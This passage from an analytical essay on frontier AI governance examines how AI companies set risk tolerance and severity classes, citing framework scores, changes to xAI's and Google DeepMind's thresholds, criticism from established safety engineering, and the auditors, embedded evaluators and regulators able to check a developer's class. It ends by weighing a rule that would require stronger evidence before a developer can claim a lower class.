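The most important result for severity classes is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Some companies described the outcomes they wanted to avoid, and OpenAI and xAI gave figures in deaths and dollars. But no company combined severity with probability or documented how it had set its tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider has nothing to compare a threshold with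 and can't tell whether it is too high.

Safeguards had the same problem. No company scored above 10% for a measurable standard, such as a limit on how often attempts to get past a model's refusals may succeed. A company that calls its safeguards sufficient is therefore using its own definition of sufficient.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published that August, omitted the capability thresholds. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the rate of AI progress with one about "substantially accelerating" it, and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, and their internal practice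 may not have become weaker, but neither gave a clear justification. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning when it removed its unilateral promise to pause.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set it far too high. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Other organisations rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because it also considers what companies do outside their frameworks. The order of the companies is therefore less informative than the gaps they have in common.

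### The objection from older safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, made a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that AI companies and AI safety organisations had replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives, a practice they called "safety revisionism". In nuclear power and defence, they said, systems had to meet a standard of acceptable risk that society had already set, whereas AI developers were choosing the threshold themselves. They wanted foundation models (their term for general-purpose models) to meet the existing standards whenever they were used in safety-critical or military systems.

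*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of the safety cases proposed for advanced AI. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead focuses on whether tests of the finished model have revealed a dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could produce "paper safety", the bureaucratic exercise mentioned earlier. The criticism also applies to classing by capability, since a developer that classes a model only after training it has already paid for the training and has a product waiting for release.

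Developers reply that the older methods assume knowledge they do not have. Cohere, for example, said it left loss of control out of its framework because studies of how likely the abilities involved are to emerge and cause harm lack mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

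The reply is fair about probabilities, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted outbreaks from which to calculate a failure rate like those in aviation. But the reply does not explain the gaps in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company can appoint them without solving any scientific problem. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance, with a median score of 20% and a best achievable score of 75%.

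The competition argument could at most justify weaker safeguards, not a lower class.

### Who can check the class

Independent checks would matter most if somebody outside the company could reject its class. Few of the current arrangements allow this.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Can the checker set the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | No, only check compliance |
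| Registered auditor in California | The developer, if it wants an audit | No, only check compliance |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | No, but some evaluators can publish their disagreement |
| European Commission | The AI Act | Yes for the systemic-risk class, but companies set the tiers within it |
| Risk function inside the company | The company | Usually it can only advise |

#### Audits in Illinois and California

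California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The engrossed bill also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted report.

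These are good protections for an audit of procedure, but under the same bill, each developer defines the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor could therefore report a violation if a company set its threshold at 100 and ignored a test result of 105, but not if the company had set the threshold at 200, even if experts thought 100 was the right figure.

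California does not require an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors with more expertise can apply for state approval as Independent Verification Organizations.

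Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new AI laws, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an audit may help a company that has chosen the wrong class. If someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it. A developer could use a clean report on its procedures to reduce its expected liability, even though the auditor never considered whether the class was right.

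California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state officials to recommend by 16 November whether approved auditors should work inside AI companies and verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments. An auditor who verified a risk assessment would come much closer to judging the severity class itself.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside experts work inside their companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, by 15 October, six METR employees had offices, equipment and internal access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

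This gives METR a much better chance than an outside auditor of noticing that a class is wrong. SecureBio, the non-profit that had helped test gpt-oss, has less freedom in its ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, even though Anthropic's choice between CB-1 and CB-2 depends on this subject. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

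Financial ties between developers and evaluators are another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois would probably not accept such a relationship in an auditor, but the pledge is voluntary and no law sets its terms.

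#### The European Commission's powers

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market.

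Of the outside bodies in the table, only the Commission can put a model in a class against its developer's wishes. But the law has only one such class, and companies set the tiers within it. The Commission can challenge a company's framework as inadequate, but its small safety unit would first have to find the mistake.

#### A risk function inside the company

In banking and other high-risk industries, companies often separate the people who assess risks from those who make decisions. Stelling and colleagues found little such separation in AI companies' frameworks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy was unclear about whether that person advises on decisions or makes them.

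OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can decide without the group. The board can reverse their decisions, which is formally a stronger check, but the directors also have to consider the company's commercial success.

The EU's Code may help counter these incentives because, according to the European Commission's guidance, signatories must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. An internal team with those resources sees evidence before any outsider does. It is most useful if it can delay a release until its objection is resolved, because a team that can only advise is easiest to overrule when a launch is close.

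### A higher bar for claiming a lower class

Requiring developers to meet the higher class's standard of evidence when they argue for a lower class would weaken the incentive without giving an outsider control over every class. This rule would extend the remedy described earlier for circular safeguard credit to every argument for a lower class.

The rule changes the first inequality by reducing the saving, S. Suppose that €10 million of the large company's €30 million saving is the cost of evidence, and the rest is security and limits on sale. Under the rule, the company pays the €10 million whichever class it claims, so the saving falls to €20 million. A 3.3% chance of the maximum fine, rather than 5%, would then be enough to deter it. The rule also produces a file of evidence for inspectors to examine, which should raise the chance of discovery.

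Several existing rules are similar. Article 52 and Anthropic's original policy both put the burden of proof on the developer claiming a lower class. Under the criteria used by Stelling and colleagues, developers should prove in advance that their safeguards meet their stated standard and have outsiders verify this. No company scored above 25% for proving that its protections against misuse were sufficient, so the rule would require much more than developers now promise.

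The main objection to starting every system in the top class is the burden on harmless systems. Every developer would have to argue for a lower class, and the paperwork would bring back the problem of saturation. But a high standard of evidence is not always hard to meet. For the wildfire detector described earlier, a short description of the design would be nearly conclusive. A weak general-purpose model is also fairly easy to clear, because it fails the tests that a dangerous model would pass.

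A bedtime-story app built on a powerful model is harder. The app looks harmless, but a user might get the model to discuss something else. Suppose that 1,000 such products use ten underlying models, and that a full safety case costs €5 million. If every product needed its own, the total would be €5 billion. If each model's provider prepared one case and each product maker spent €20,000 showing that it had not removed safeguards or added dangerous tools, the total would be:

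10 × €5 million + 1,000 × €20,000 = €70 million

That is €70,000 per product on average, which a large company could easily afford but a volunteer might not. Regulators could reduce the burden further by accepting a standard declaration from developers whose products leave the provider's safeguards unchanged. This would not work for developers building on open weights, who would have to rely on evidence that the model itself is not dangerous enough for the higher class.

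The rule therefore needs a trigger that exempts most systems, such as a test result near a threshold, a large amount of training compute, or a realistic misuse scenario. Any single trigger will misclassify some systems. When Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. A rule that applied when any one of several triggers was met would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. If developers chose the trigger themselves, they could avoid the rule as easily as they can now choose a convenient threshold.
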